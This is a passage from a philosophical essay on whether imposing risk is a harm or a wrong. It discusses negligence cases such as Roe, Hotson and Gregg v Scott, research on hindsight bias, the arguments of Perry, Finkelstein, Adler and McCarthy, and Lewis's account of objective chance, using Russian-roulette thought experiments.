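The outside of an ampoule could carry germs, and a needle that touched it could infect the patient. To prevent this, the hospital's senior anaesthetist had begun soaking the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, and his colleague adopted the method. The colleague knew that phenol would be very dangerous if it got into the spine, so he inspected every ampoule for cracks. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped into the two ampoules through cracks too fine to see or feel, and had destroyed the nerves.

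The judge found that competent anaesthetists in general would not have recognised this danger in 1947. The first British warning appeared in a 1951 textbook. The Court of Appeal agreed that the anaesthetist had not been negligent, and Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that by 1954 it would be negligent not to realise the danger.

The danger existed before 1951. The textbook said that ampoules were commonly stored in alcohol or spirit, and that this had probably caused some of the reported cases of paralysis after spinal anaesthesia. So storing ampoules in disinfectant may already have been injuring patients at some rate before anyone recognised the cause. On a fact-relative standard, the anaesthetist failed in his duty but had an excellent excuse. The judges held instead that he had committed no breach.

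But the Court of Appeal also considered what he should have known. Lord Justice Morris wrote that a court must judge conduct in 1947 by the knowledge that people then had or ought reasonably to have had, including what was in the medical literature. An anaesthetist who went on soaking ampoules after 1951 because he had not read the textbook would have been negligent, however sincere he was. Ross, by contrast, would have judged the anaesthetist by his own view of the facts, provided that he had considered the matter as fully as time allowed. Philosophers have since proposed a moral version of the court's reasonable-person standard.

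The standard also excluded some of what was known in 1947. Some hospitals and the laboratory that made the anaesthetic dyed the disinfectant a deep colour, which would have made a leak easy to see. American publications had also mentioned colouring. The anaesthetist had never heard of deep dye as a precaution, and the only British paper on the method that anyone could trace did not mention it. He could have given the instruction to a nurse in one sentence. Lord Justice Somervell nevertheless thought it wrong to infer negligence merely because other hospitals took the precaution. The relevant evidence was therefore what a competent anaesthetist would have had, which was still more than the least informed doctor knew.

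The judges also considered the conduct of whoever had cracked the ampoules. Denning accepted that someone in the hospital must have been careless with them. But a person who knocked two ampoules together would expect any crack to show on inspection, and so could foresee only the loss of some anaesthetic. Denning thought the right question was whether the harm fell "within the risk" that made the conduct negligent, and he concluded that paralysis fell outside it. The size of the risk and the kind of harm it threatened both depended on what a reasonable person could have foreseen.

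Denning went further and said that nobody owes a duty of care to a person whom he could not reasonably foresee injuring. On that view, the two patients had no legal claim against the anaesthetist, rather than a claim whose violation his ignorance excused. This is close to Zimmerman's position on rights. But Denning also warned that if hospitals had to pay for everything that goes wrong, doctors would think more of their own safety than of their patients' good. That reason does not concern what one person owes another, so a rule that judges adopt partly because of it is weak evidence of what the anaesthetist morally owed his patients.

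### Hotson and a fate already settled

Even if a defendant was careless, the claimant must prove that the carelessness caused the claimant harm. In civil cases, English judges decide what happened in the past on the balance of probabilities. They treat an event as certain if it is more than 50 per cent likely to have happened, and otherwise as not having happened.

*Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), which Bowen calls the paradigm legal case on whether risk is itself a harm, tested this rule. A boy, Stephen Hotson, fell out of a tree and broke his hip. The hospital negligently missed the fracture for five days, and loss of blood supply permanently damaged the joint. The trial judge found that the fall had probably torn so many blood vessels that the damage was already inevitable, but that there was a 25 per cent chance that enough had survived for prompt treatment to save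 the joint. He awarded damages for the loss of that chance, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

The House of Lords unanimously reversed the decision. Prompt treatment would have saved the hip only if enough blood vessels had survived the fall, and that was already settled when the boy reached the hospital. The 25 per cent described how far the evidence before the judge supported the view that enough had survived. Since it was below 50 per cent, the joint counted in law as already lost, and the hospital's mistake as having caused him no loss.

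This argument depends only on the ordinary assumption that there was a fact about how many of the boy's blood vessels were intact when he arrived, so it doesn't require determinism. He was like a person facing a revolver whose cylinder has already stopped, and even someone who believes that a spin has objective chances could therefore accept the decision.

### Gregg and the laws of causality

In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), it is harder to say that the patient's fate was settled. In November 1994, Malcolm Gregg showed his doctor a lump under his arm. The doctor told him it was harmless fatty tissue and did not refer him to a hospital. The lump was a cancer of the lymphatic system, and the mistake delayed his treatment by about nine months. On the statistical evidence, 42 of every 100 patients in his condition would survive more than ten years with prompt treatment. The delay reduced that number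 to 25.

The trial judge found that the doctor had been negligent but dismissed the claim, because Gregg would probably not have survived for ten years in any case. The House of Lords upheld the decision by three votes to two. Lords Hoffmann and Phillips and Baroness Hale formed the majority, and Lords Nicholls and Hope dissented.

Lord Hoffmann gave a general reason for refusing to compensate a lost chance. He said the law regards the world as in principle bound by laws of causality, so that everything has a determinate cause even when nobody knows what it is. Gregg's genetic make-up may have fixed the course of his disease before he saw the doctor, or later events for which the doctor was not responsible may have affected it. Either way, the outcome was not random. On this view, apparent chance is only lack of knowledge, and courts deal with that by requiring the claimant to prove his case.

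Lord Hoffmann drew on a Canadian case much like Gregg's, *Laferrière v Lawson* (1991), in which Justice Gonthier had refused to treat an illness as if it were a lottery. But the argument goes well beyond *Hotson*, where the boy's blood vessels were in a particular condition when the hospital failed to examine him. Nobody identified a comparable fact about Gregg that settled in November 1994 whether treatment would cure him. To conclude that his outcome was still fixed, one has to assume determinism. Lord Hoffmann presented determinism as an assumption of the law and offered no evidence from physics or medicine that it is true.

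The law does not apply the assumption everywhere, either. Once a claimant has proved that a defendant injured his hand, the judge estimates the probability that it will later become arthritic and adjusts the damages accordingly. Yet if everything has a determinate cause, it is already settled whether the hand will become arthritic. Lord Hoffmann would reply that courts use such estimates only to measure the consequences of an injury that the defendant has admittedly caused, whereas Gregg had not shown that the delay would shorten his life. This legal distinction is coherent, but it concerns what a claimant must prove and in what order, and does not show that the probability of arthritis is more real than the probability of surviving cancer.

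Lord Hoffmann recognised human action as one striking exception to the assumption, because the law treats people as having free will. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), for example, a woman won damages after the defendant deprived her of the chance to compete for a prize in a beauty contest. Commenting on *Gregg v Scott* on the day of the judgment, Stevens (2005) questioned whether chances that depend on human decisions are different, and quoted an old judicial remark that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. Lord Hoffmann admitted that the basis of these cases was more complex. Judges require a claimant to prove on the balance of probabilities what he would have done, but award damages for the chance that a third party would have acted in his favour, a difference Lord Hoffmann attributed to policy.

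### What the dissenting judges saw

Lord Nicholls thought it irrational to treat a 45 per cent prospect of recovery as worthless and a 55 per cent prospect as certain. A doctor's duty is to improve the patient's prospects, he argued, so the law should provide a remedy when the doctor negligently reduces them. Otherwise the duty to a patient with poor prospects would be empty. In his example, the rule he opposed allows damages for a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60 to 40 per cent, but not for one whose chance falls from 40 per cent to nothing.

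The table compares 100 patients of each kind, assuming that delay never helps anybody, so that everyone who recovers after late treatment would also have recovered after prompt treatment. The fourth column gives the number of patients who did badly because of the delay, and the fifth gives them as a share of everyone who did badly after it.

| Patient | Good outcomes with prompt treatment | Good outcomes after the delay | Patients harmed by the delay | Share of bad outcomes due to the delay | Damages for the bad outcome under the majority's rule |
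|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Nicholls's first example | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 of 60, or 33% | full |
| Lord Nicholls's second example | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 of 100, or 40% | none |
| Gregg | 42 | 25 | 17 | 17 of 75, or 23% | none |
| Hotson | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 100, or 25% | none |

Under the rule, a patient receives full damages when the probability that the delay caused the bad outcome is one in three, but nothing when it is 40 per cent. This happens because courts consider how likely he was to recover with prompt treatment, and ignore the fact that he did not recover after late treatment. That fact makes it more likely that nothing would have saved him. The balance of probabilities therefore also depends on which evidence is counted, and here courts use only part of what is known by the time of the trial.

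The doctor's lawyers argued that Gregg's chance was a statistic about other people. Suppose that losing ten-year survival deserves £100,000. If the court paid each of 100 such patients £17,000 for a lost 17 per cent chance, it would award £1.7 million in total, which is what the 17 harmed patients lost. But each of those 17 would receive about a sixth of what he was due, and the other 83 would be paid despite losing nothing. Lord Nicholls called the logic of this objection impeccable but rejected it. Nobody could tell which patients had been harmed, and because of the doctor's negligence, nobody would ever learn how Gregg would have responded to prompt treatment.

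Lord Nicholls said that the figure of 42 per cent represented the reality of Gregg's position "so far as medical knowledge is concerned", and did not claim that it was an objective chance. He would have allowed claims for a lost chance only where the patient's condition involved uncertainty that medical opinion could not resolve, and would have left courts to settle ordinary disagreements between expert witnesses in the usual way. The lost chance was therefore an evidential probability, relative to the best medical evidence rather than the doctor's own evidence.

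This also allowed him to leave *Hotson* unchanged, because once the judge had decided the boy's condition on the balance of probabilities, there was no serious doubt about what treatment would have done. Lord Hoffmann objected that no principle supported the distinction. Hotson could not prove his case because nobody had examined his blood vessels in time, and the hospital was to blame for that. If anything, this made the rule more unfair to him than to a patient whom medical science could not help. The distinction would also shift as medicine improved. If a test could one day show which 42 patients in 100 would respond, a case like Gregg's would become a case like Hotson's, even though the disease and the doctor's mistake were the same.

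Lord Hope agreed with Lord Nicholls and also relied on the finding that the delay had allowed the tumour to spread, causing severe pain. This was a physical injury that the negligence had probably caused. But Gregg had sought damages only for his reduced prospects, not for pain and suffering.

Other reasons supported the majority. Lord Hoffmann thought that making doctors pay for possible harm would have enormous consequences for insurers and the National Health Service, and that Parliament should decide whether to do it. According to Stevens, Baroness Hale reasoned that a lost chance of money is itself an economic loss, but a lost chance of avoiding physical injury is not a physical injury. This argument doesn't depend on causality. Hogg, in *Re-establishing Orthodoxy in the Realm of Causation*, also argues that the House of Lords decided the case correctly. One can accept all these reasons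 and still believe that Gregg had a real chance and lost part of it.

### Later cases, and what compensation can show

The following year, in *Barker v Corus* (2006), Lord Hoffmann himself described the creation of a risk as the damage for which a defendant was liable. Several employers had exposed the workers in the case to asbestos, and the workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Nobody could prove whose asbestos was responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords had already allowed such workers to sue an employer who had only increased the risk. In *Barker*, the Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the risk he had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months and made each employer liable for the whole loss. Even under *Barker*, a worker had to have the disease before he could claim.

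The House of Lords refused to extend liability to risk alone in the *Rothwell* litigation (2007). The claimants had symptomless scarring around the lungs from asbestos, and they were anxious about the risk of serious disease from their exposure. The judges held that the scars, the risk and the anxiety did not entitle them to damages, either alone or together. In *Tabet v Gett* (2010), the High Court of Australia likewise rejected damages for a lost chance of a better medical outcome, though a court in New South Wales had allowed them in 2004. These decisions did not change the result in Gregg's case.

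Even if the law compensates people only when they are injured, exposing someone to a risk may wrong him whether or not the harm occurs. Handfield and Pisciotta show this in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* They defend a theory by the philosopher David McCarthy, on which people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, and anyone who infringes the right owes compensation. Suppose I expose you to a one-in-ten risk of losing $100. I could pay you $10 immediately, or I could guarantee to pay you $100 if the loss occurs, which would leave your prospects as good as they were before. A legal system that compensates only injured people could be offering everyone the second kind of guarantee, and it would then look exactly like a system that recognises no right against risk.

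They also deny that losing a chance differs in any deep way from being exposed to a risk. If a toxic substance raises someone's probability of developing an incurable cancer from 10 to 15 per cent, we can say that it exposed her to an additional risk or that she lost part of her chance of surviving. Yet they concede that the simpler theory, on which the law repairs harm that a wrongdoer has caused, probably interprets existing law better. Their argument shows only that the law's silence about unrealised risks is compatible with a moral right against them. It doesn't show that there is such a right, or which kind of probability would infringe it. (Perry had used the lost-chance cases from 1995 to argue that risk is not a form of harm.)

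### Judging a precaution after the flood

The principle in *Roe* requires people to set aside what they have learned since the accident. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether people can do this. Participants considered whether a city should take, or should have taken, precautions to protect a riverside property from flooding. One group reviewed the evidence as if at an administrative hearing before any flood. A second reviewed parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood had damaged the property. A third also judged the case after the flood, but under a procedure designed to counteract hindsight.

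Twenty-four per cent of those who judged in foresight thought that the city should take the precaution, while 57 per cent of those who judged in hindsight thought that it had been negligent not to. The hindsight group also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability. The procedure meant to counteract hindsight made no significant difference. If real jurors behave in the same way, a city could lose in court after a flood because of a decision that most people would have approved in advance.

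The experiment used a single scenario, and its two main groups had somewhat different tasks. One decided whether to spend public money on a precaution, and the other decided whether a city should compensate a flooded owner. Some of the gap may come from sympathy for the owner or from the change of setting, but the higher probability estimates suggest that hindsight contributed too.

It can be reasonable to raise an estimate of flood risk after a flood, because the flood is evidence about the river. Suppose a city's engineers think it equally likely that the river has a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of flooding in any year. Their estimate for the coming year is 5.5 per cent. If the river floods that year, the higher figure becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and sensible engineers will raise their estimate for the next year to about 9.2 per cent. The mistake Denning warned against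 is judging the city's earlier decision as though the city already had that evidence.

Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń studied the effect at greater length in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023). Participants thought harm had been more probable when it occurred than when it did not, and consequently judged the agent more negligent and culpable. Kneer and Skoczeń used several methods to check whether the difference in perceived probability was a reasonable response to the outcome, and concluded that it was a systematic distortion. They also tried three strategies for reducing it, only some of which worked well.

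Neither study reproduces a jury that has heard days of evidence and then deliberated, and in England a judge sitting alone decides almost every negligence claim. But the findings make it risky to rely on people's reactions to real accidents when asking which probability makes an act wrong. Someone may blame a driver more after a collision because she thinks the outcome itself matters morally, or because the collision has led her to overestimate how dangerous the driving was. Moore could accept the first explanation, but the second is a mistake about the evidence that any theory of wrongful risk should exclude. The revolver cases avoid this problem because the hammer falls on an empty chamber in all of them. If people judge the shooter in Blank as harshly as the shooter in Live Round, a difference in outcome can't be the reason.

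## 1995 to 2007: Perry's argument from determinism and the replies

In *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995), the legal philosopher Stephen Perry asked how the idea of risk would be affected if everything has a determinate cause. He returned to the subject in *Risk, Harms, Interests, and Rights* (2007). Lord Hoffmann assumed this kind of determinism in *Gregg v Scott*, ten years after the 1995 paper, and the assumption is common in this part of the law. *Risk, causation, and harm* (2009) calls tort law "deterministic in its view of causal relationships", because a defendant's act either did or did not cause the injury, even if nobody can tell which.

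Perry argued that exposure to risk is not itself a form of harm. If it were, a patient like Gregg would have suffered damage as soon as his doctor's mistake reduced his chances, and courts could compensate him under the ordinary rule that negligent people pay for the harm they cause. Perry did not deny that imposing a risk can be wrong. Handfield and Pisciotta point out that he also deliberately did not conclude that the law should never hold people liable for risks alone.

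### The argument

Perry's argument, which Handfield and Pisciotta report in detail, runs as follows:

1. If exposure to risk is a harm, the risk must consist either in an evidential probability or in an objective one.
2. Suppose the evidential probability that an act will injure someone is 0.25 but, unknown to anyone, the objective probability is zero. It was reasonable to believe that the act imposed a risk, but it imposed none, and so it did no harm.
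3. So if any kind of risk is a harm, it is objective risk.
4. An act's objective risk is the relative frequency of injury among intrinsically similar acts.
5. Every act belongs to many classes of similar acts, some broader than others, and the frequency of injury can differ from class to class.
6. If determinism is true, each act also belongs to a class so narrow that either every act in it causes injury or none does. In that class the frequency is 1 or 0.
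7. If the narrowest class gives the true risk, the risk is 1 whenever injury follows and 0 whenever it doesn't, so the risk adds nothing to the injury.
8. If a broader class gives the true risk, we have to choose the class, and we generally choose the narrowest one for which we know the frequency. The size of the risk then depends on how much we know.
9. Whether someone has suffered a harm does not depend on how much anyone knows.
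10. So risk is not plausibly a form of harm.

Step 5 is the reference class problem, which appeared in the dog-walking example. To see how it affects the revolver, suppose people spin 600 revolvers, each with one live round, and pull each trigger once. Suppose also that the guns fire more often after a gentle push on the cylinder than after a hard one.

| Class of trigger pulls | Pulls | Shots | Frequency |
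|---|---|---|---|
| All pulls after a spin | 600 | 100 | 1/6 |
| Pulls after a gentle push | 200 | 60 | 3/10 |
| Pulls after a hard push | 400 | 40 | 1/10 |
| Pulls that match in push, friction, starting position and everything else that affects where the cylinder stops | any number | all or none | 1 or 0 |

If the shooter in Live Round pushed hard, her housemate's risk was 1/6 in the broadest reference class, 1/10 in the "hard push" class and 0 in the narrowest. All three are correct frequencies. Perry wrote that "there is nothing magical about the particular reference class selected".

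Suppose that nobody had studied pushes when she played her game, and that an engineer published the table a year later. The narrowest class with a known frequency would change, and the sleeper's risk on the night of the game would fall from 1/6 to 1/10. If the risk was a harm, publishing the table made a past harm smaller, but publishing information can't make a past bullet wound smaller. Judgements of carelessness don't have this problem, since they are meant to vary with what people could have known at the time, as in *Roe*.

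Handfield and Pisciotta don't think these results are absurd enough to make the idea of risk as harm incoherent. Perry's opponents can also dispute some of the steps. Step 6 assumes determinism, which may be false. If radioactive decay is a matter of chance, a device that releases poison when a particular radium atom decays imposes an objective risk that no narrower reference class would turn into 0 or 1. That risk would not depend on the outcome or on anyone's knowledge. But this reply may not work for revolvers or cricket balls.

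However, the frequency reading causes trouble even without determinism. If a frequency is the share of *actual* acts that cause injury, a detailed enough description will fit only one act, and the frequency will be 0 or 1 simply because that act either injured someone or didn't. To avoid this, we have to define the frequency as the share of acts that *would* cause injury if people performed them many times in the same conditions. That share is bound to be 0 or 1 only if determinism is true.

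Perry's opponents could also give up the frequency reading, though Handfield and Pisciotta think an analogous argument works against other accounts of objective probability. Philosophers who believe in deterministic chance, such as Gallow in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, would disagree.

### Is anyone worse off for being at risk?

In 2003 Claire Finkelstein defended the view that Perry attacked, arguing that exposing someone to an objective risk of harm is itself a harm because it sets back her welfare interests. These are basic interests, such as health and physical safety, that people need to protect whatever else they want from life. Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, contrasts them with goals such as professional achievement or political power, and notes that defenders of risk as harm apply their thesis only to welfare interests. On this view, a reckless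 driver who makes it more likely that you will break your back harms you even if he misses, but a rival does not harm you by making it less likely that you will become a senator.

Finkelstein can accept Perry's example of the 0.25 probability, because her theory also implies that there was no harm if the objective risk was zero. It implies the same about the sleeper in Blank. Her disagreement with Perry must therefore come later in the argument. She needs an objective risk between 0 and 1, and a reason to think that it makes a person worse off.

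People's efforts to avoid risk are poor evidence that the frequency of harm itself sets back their interests. They accept lower pay for safer jobs, and nobody would agree to share a flat with the shooter in Live Round if another was available at the same rent. But suppose the sleeper could have paid to stop the game, and somebody he trusted had told him beforehand that the cylinder would stop on an empty chamber. He would have had no reason to pay, apart from his dislike of being used in a game, even though a sixth of such revolvers would still fire. He wants not to be shot, and the frequency matters to him only when he doesn't know whether he will be.

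A defender of Finkelstein could reply that safety is more than the absence of injury. Someone who escapes a bullet by luck was not safe, and being safe may be good for people in itself. This seems right about how we use the word "safe", but it does not solve the reference class problem. How unsafe the sleeper was still depends on whether we compare his case with all spins or only with those that began with a hard push.

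Perry (2003) also argued, in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, that harm requires a setback to an interest, but that not every such setback is a harm. In his view, a harm has to come about through a causal process that leaves one of the person's interests worse off than it was before. He rejected the more common counterfactual test, which Bowen uses.

These tests give different answers about a passenger whose taxi driver carelessly crashes on the way to the airport. The passenger breaks his leg and misses his flight, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. By the counterfactual test, the driver seems not to have harmed the passenger, who would otherwise be dead. By Perry's historical test, the driver did harm him, because his leg was sound before and is now broken.

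As Placani notes, anyone who defines risk as an increase in the probability of harm must also choose a baseline from which to measure the increase. Suppose a factory's fumes raise a woman's probability of cancer from 10 to 15 per cent, but another factory was about to open that would have raised it by the same amount instead. The first factory increased her risk relative to what it was before, but not relative to what it would have been without that factory. A theory of risk as harm therefore needs a baseline in addition to a kind of probability and a reference class.

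The American legal scholar Matthew Adler agreed with Finkelstein that risk can set back a person's welfare but disagreed about which kind of risk does. He argued in 2003 that a Bayesian risk of death, meaning someone's degree of belief that a person will die, sets back that person's welfare. He denied that a frequentist risk, meaning how often people like her die from threats of the same kind, affects her welfare.

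Perry's example is awkward for Adler. If somebody's credence that a man will be shot is 0.25 and the gun can't fire, it is hard to see how that credence makes his life go worse, especially if he never hears about it. It is also unclear whose credence matters. In Predictor, the shooter's credence is 1/6 and the onlooker's is 0, and they can't both determine whether the sleeper's life is set back. Adler's view is easier to accept if "worse off" means having worse prospects, as judged by someone who must choose between policies. An official who doesn't know which residents a chemical will poison can sensibly regard all of them as worse off in that sense.

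Adler was mainly concerned with such officials. American agencies often decide how strictly to regulate a toxin by estimating its "individual risk", the probability of death it adds for a particular person, often the one most exposed. Depending on the agency and the hazard, they may treat a risk of one in a million, one in 100,000 or even one in 1,000 as too small to matter. Adler showed in 2005 that these estimates are frequencies, and argued that they are a poor basis for regulation on several moral views, not only the view that welfare is all that counts.

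He also complained that individual risk ignores how many people are exposed. If a chemical imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on each of 1,000 people, we should expect 0.001 deaths. If it imposes the same risk on each of 100 million people, we should expect 100. An agency that looks only at individual risk will treat the two chemicals alike. This objection doesn't depend on the dispute about probability, since an agency could multiply either a frequency or a credence by the number of people exposed. Adler's later book on the ethics of such regulation, *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, evaluates policies by how well people's whole lives go.

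### McCarthy's right against risk

David McCarthy asked what rights people have, rather than what harms them. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) argued that we have a right against risk, a claim he called the Risk Thesis. Handfield and Pisciotta rely on this right.

The thesis looks much too strict, because nearly everything we do imposes some risk on somebody. McCarthy replied that it can be permissible to infringe a right. If you are on holiday and I will die without a little of the drug in your cupboard, I may take it, though it is yours and I will have to compensate you. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, he held that infringing a right is permissible, roughly, if it does enough good to outweigh the burden on the right-holder. He measured the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. An ordinary drive imposes such a small burden that the driver's pleasure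 can justify it, while speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital.

A pleasure drive may impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on someone who lives near the road. A game of Russian roulette played on him with one bullet in a million chambers may impose the same risk and give the player as much pleasure as the driver. Many people would permit the drive and forbid the game. McCarthy suggested that they are responding to the player's intentions, which a theory of rights can take into account.

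He considered a weaker thesis, on which we have rights only against high risks, but rejected it partly because of cases involving many people. Suppose that one in 100,000 counts as a high risk of death and one in a million does not. Smith can save money by dumping a chemical in either a pond or a river. Using the pond would expose one neighbour to a risk of one in 100,000, while using the river would expose a million people to a risk of one in a million each. On average, using the river would cause one death and using the pond only 0.00001. Yet the weaker thesis implies that Smith infringes somebody's right only if he uses the pond.

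McCarthy is also the source of the two ways of compensating someone for a risk, which are paying at once (his Direct Payment Rule) and guaranteeing to pay if the harm occurs (his Natural Lottery Rule).

Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-1,000 risk of an illness that costs each sufferer $50,000. Under the Direct Payment Rule, the factory pays each neighbour $50, or $50,000 in total. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, it pays $50,000 to each neighbour who falls ill, which will be one person on average. McCarthy holds that either rule fully compensates all 1,000 neighbours, including those who stay healthy.

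He thought that the Natural Lottery Rule should govern most risks. It requires far fewer payments, and nobody needs to know how large the risk was. But money can't compensate a person for dying, so Handfield and Pisciotta recommend a direct payment in a case from McCarthy, in which scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor called Jones to radiation that slightly increases her probability of an incurable cancer. They suggest paying her the amount for which she would have agreed to the exposure beforehand.

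McCarthy assumed that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences, not its actual ones. He did not say which kind of probability determines the expected consequences. But he allowed that someone might infringe a right while reasonably unaware of doing so, which suggests that a risk can exist without showing up in the agent's evidence. The shooter in Thought Empty could be an example.

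### From harm to wrong

Perry's argument seems to threaten McCarthy's theory. If risk is not a harm, and people should pay compensation only for harm, nobody should pay for imposing a risk. Handfield and Pisciotta reject the premise about compensation. McCarthy's theory requires only that imposing a risk be a *wrong*, because the duty to compensate arises from infringing a right.

*Unrealized Torts* (2002) defends, at least as an account of the law, the view of negligence that Handfield and Pisciotta have to resist. It argues that the law gives people duties to take care not to injure others, rather than duties to avoid creating risks of injury, and that exposure to a heightened risk of illness is not a harm for which someone can sue. Handfield and Pisciotta can accept much of this as a description of what courts do, because they offer a moral standard for judging the law.

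They see that Perry's argument might still apply to wrongs. If the wrong depends on objective risk, the reference class problem returns. And if determinism is true, they concede that McCarthy's theory becomes "at best, redundant". Suppose one of the factory's neighbours was always going to fall ill because of the fumes, and the other 999 never were. Her objective risk was 1 and theirs was 0, so even the Direct Payment Rule would require the factory to pay her $50,000 and the others nothing. The Natural Lottery Rule and an ordinary rule of compensation for harm would already require the same payments.

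Handfield and Pisciotta therefore make the wrong depend on evidential probability, as Perry himself did when he discussed responsibility. This is the probability we could reasonably expect the agent to arrive at, given shared standards of reasoning, rather than whatever probability she actually had in mind, since a person should not escape liability by calculating badly. They argue that Perry's objection to evidential risk as a harm does not apply here, because what an agent knew can affect whether she acted wrongly even though it can't affect whether someone else was harmed. If we later discovered that the laws of physics had guaranteed an empty chamber, we would still judge that the Russian roulette player acted wrongly, because she had no access to that information.

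The reference class problem also arises for probabilities based on evidence. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* discusses what a doctor could mean by telling a patient he has a 10 per cent chance of a stroke in the next five years, and cites Alan Hájek's argument that the problem affects every interpretation of probability. If the patient is a smoker who runs marathons, the doctor may have figures for smokers and figures for runners but none for people who are both. Her evidence may not determine how much weight to give each.

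Still, the problem does less damage to a theory of wrongs. Perry's complaint was that the choice of class depends on what we know, and this is no objection if wrongness is supposed to depend on what the agent could have known. What remains is a need to say which class a reasonable agent would use. (John Oberdiek, who according to Jotwell found purely objective accounts of risk "insufficiently practical" largely because of this problem, later built his theory around a reasonable person's judgement.)

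### Can the complaint rest on evidence the victim never had?

Handfield and Pisciotta's reply explains why the shooter in Live Round acted wrongly even if determinism is true. But McCarthy's thesis is about rights, so it requires that the shooter wronged *her housemate*. He was asleep and had no evidence about the gun. If the wrong consists in a probability on the shooter's evidence, his complaint is based on information he never had.

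The sleeper could be wronged without ever finding out, as people are when a friend secretly reads their letters. A victim's complaint can also be partly about the agent's state of mind. Suppose a man tells his wife that he was at the office, and thinks he is lying because he has forgotten that he did stop there. What he told her is true, but she could still resent his attempt to deceive her. The sleeper could likewise complain that the shooter was willing to gamble with his life for fun. He could make the same complaint in Blank, because her evidence there was almost the same.

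But this complaint is about how she treated him, not about any danger he was in. It may also apply too widely. Suppose the shooter fires at what she reasonably takes to be her sleeping housemate, but the shape under the blanket is a pile of pillows and he is in another city. The evidential probability that she will shoot him is still close to 1/6. If that is enough to infringe his right against risk, then she imposed a risk on him even though he was in another city. If it isn't enough, then the right depends partly on the facts, and we need to know why his presence in the room matters but the contents of the cartridge do not.

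Negligence law doesn't help to answer this. Handfield and Pisciotta rely on the rule that nobody is liable for an accident that was unforeseeable on the evidence of the time. That rule makes foreseeable risk necessary for a wrong, not sufficient, and in Blank we need to know whether evidence of danger is sufficient when there was no danger. Their judgement about the Russian roulette player is more relevant, but someone could agree that she acted wrongly, as Prichard's driver does on an empty road, and still deny that she wronged anybody.

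Compensation makes the difficulty more obvious. Suppose a gunshot wound would be a $600,000 loss to the sleeper. In Blank, the evidential probability of injury was about 0.165, so under the Direct Payment Rule the shooter owes him $99,000. McCarthy would say that the money makes up for the sleeper's worse prospects, but they were worse only on the shooter's evidence. On the evidence of whoever put the blank in the gun, they were no worse. Handfield and Pisciotta agree with Perry that such a risk is not a harm, so they can't say that the payment makes up for a harm either.

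They could avoid the payment by applying the Natural Lottery Rule to cases like this. The shooter would then owe the sleeper only a guarantee of compensation for an injury that her gun could not have caused.

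## 1980 to 2021: whether a deterministic world contains chances

If the gun in Live Round had an objective chance of firing, the sleeper would have a complaint that didn't depend on what the shooter knew. The sleeper in Blank would have no such complaint, since a blank has no chance of wounding him. Perry argued that determinism reduces every such chance to 0 or 1, but he took chances to be frequencies, and many philosophers of science do not.

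Most of them start from David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). Lewis thought that a coin has some chance of landing heads on its next toss whatever anybody believes about it, and even if no other coin like it exists. He argued that this chance can't be a frequency, because a coin with a 50 per cent chance of heads on each toss has some chance of producing any frequency of heads. In ten tosses, for example, it has about a 12 per cent chance of landing heads exactly seven times, and the frequency would then be 70 per cent while the chance of heads on each toss was still 50 per cent.

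### The Principal Principle

Lewis thought that everything we know about chance follows from one rule connecting it with credence. He called it the Principal Principle:

C(A | XE) = x

C stands for the credences a reasonable person would have before getting any evidence, and the bar means "given". A is an outcome, such as a shot. X is the claim that the chance of A at a certain time is x. E is any other evidence that is "admissible" at that time. So someone who is sure the chance of a shot is 1/6, and whose other evidence is all admissible, should be 1/6 confident that the gun will fire.

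Someone who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. In Lewis's example, a person has a credence of 27 per cent that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, 22 per cent that it is 35 per cent, and 51 per cent that it is 80 per cent. Her credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62 per cent.

Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. Suppose you are certain that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads at noon, and you then learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. That is a good reason to doubt that the chance is 50 per cent, but if you remain certain that it is, your credence in heads should stay at 50 per cent. A witness's report that the noon toss came up heads is inadmissible, because it should make you nearly certain of heads even though you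 still think that the chance just before noon was 50 per cent.

Lewis did not define admissibility, but he held that facts about the past and present are generally admissible, however hard they are to discover. These facts include every detail of the coin and of the hand that tosses it.

In Predictor, an onlooker knows that no shot will come. If she has seen the future, her knowledge is inadmissible, so her credence in a shot can be 0 while the chance is 1/6. But if she worked out the result from the push, the friction and the laws of motion, she used only information that Lewis counts as admissible. If those facts and laws settle that the gun won't fire, the chance of a shot was 0 whether or not anybody did the calculation.

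### A cylinder that has already stopped

Chances also change with time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42 per cent when she goes in, 26 per cent at 11:30 after some bad luck, and 78 per cent at 11:45. She gets there at 11:49. Lewis writes that "what's past is no longer chancy", so from then on the chance is 100 per cent.

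So even if determinism is false and the spin in Live Round really does have a one-in-six chance of lining up the live round, pulling the trigger never has a one-in-six chance of killing anyone. By the time the shooter pulls it, the position of the bullet is a fact about the past, and the chance of a shot is already 0. If the cylinder had stopped on the live round, the chance would have been 1, or slightly less because cartridges sometimes misfire.

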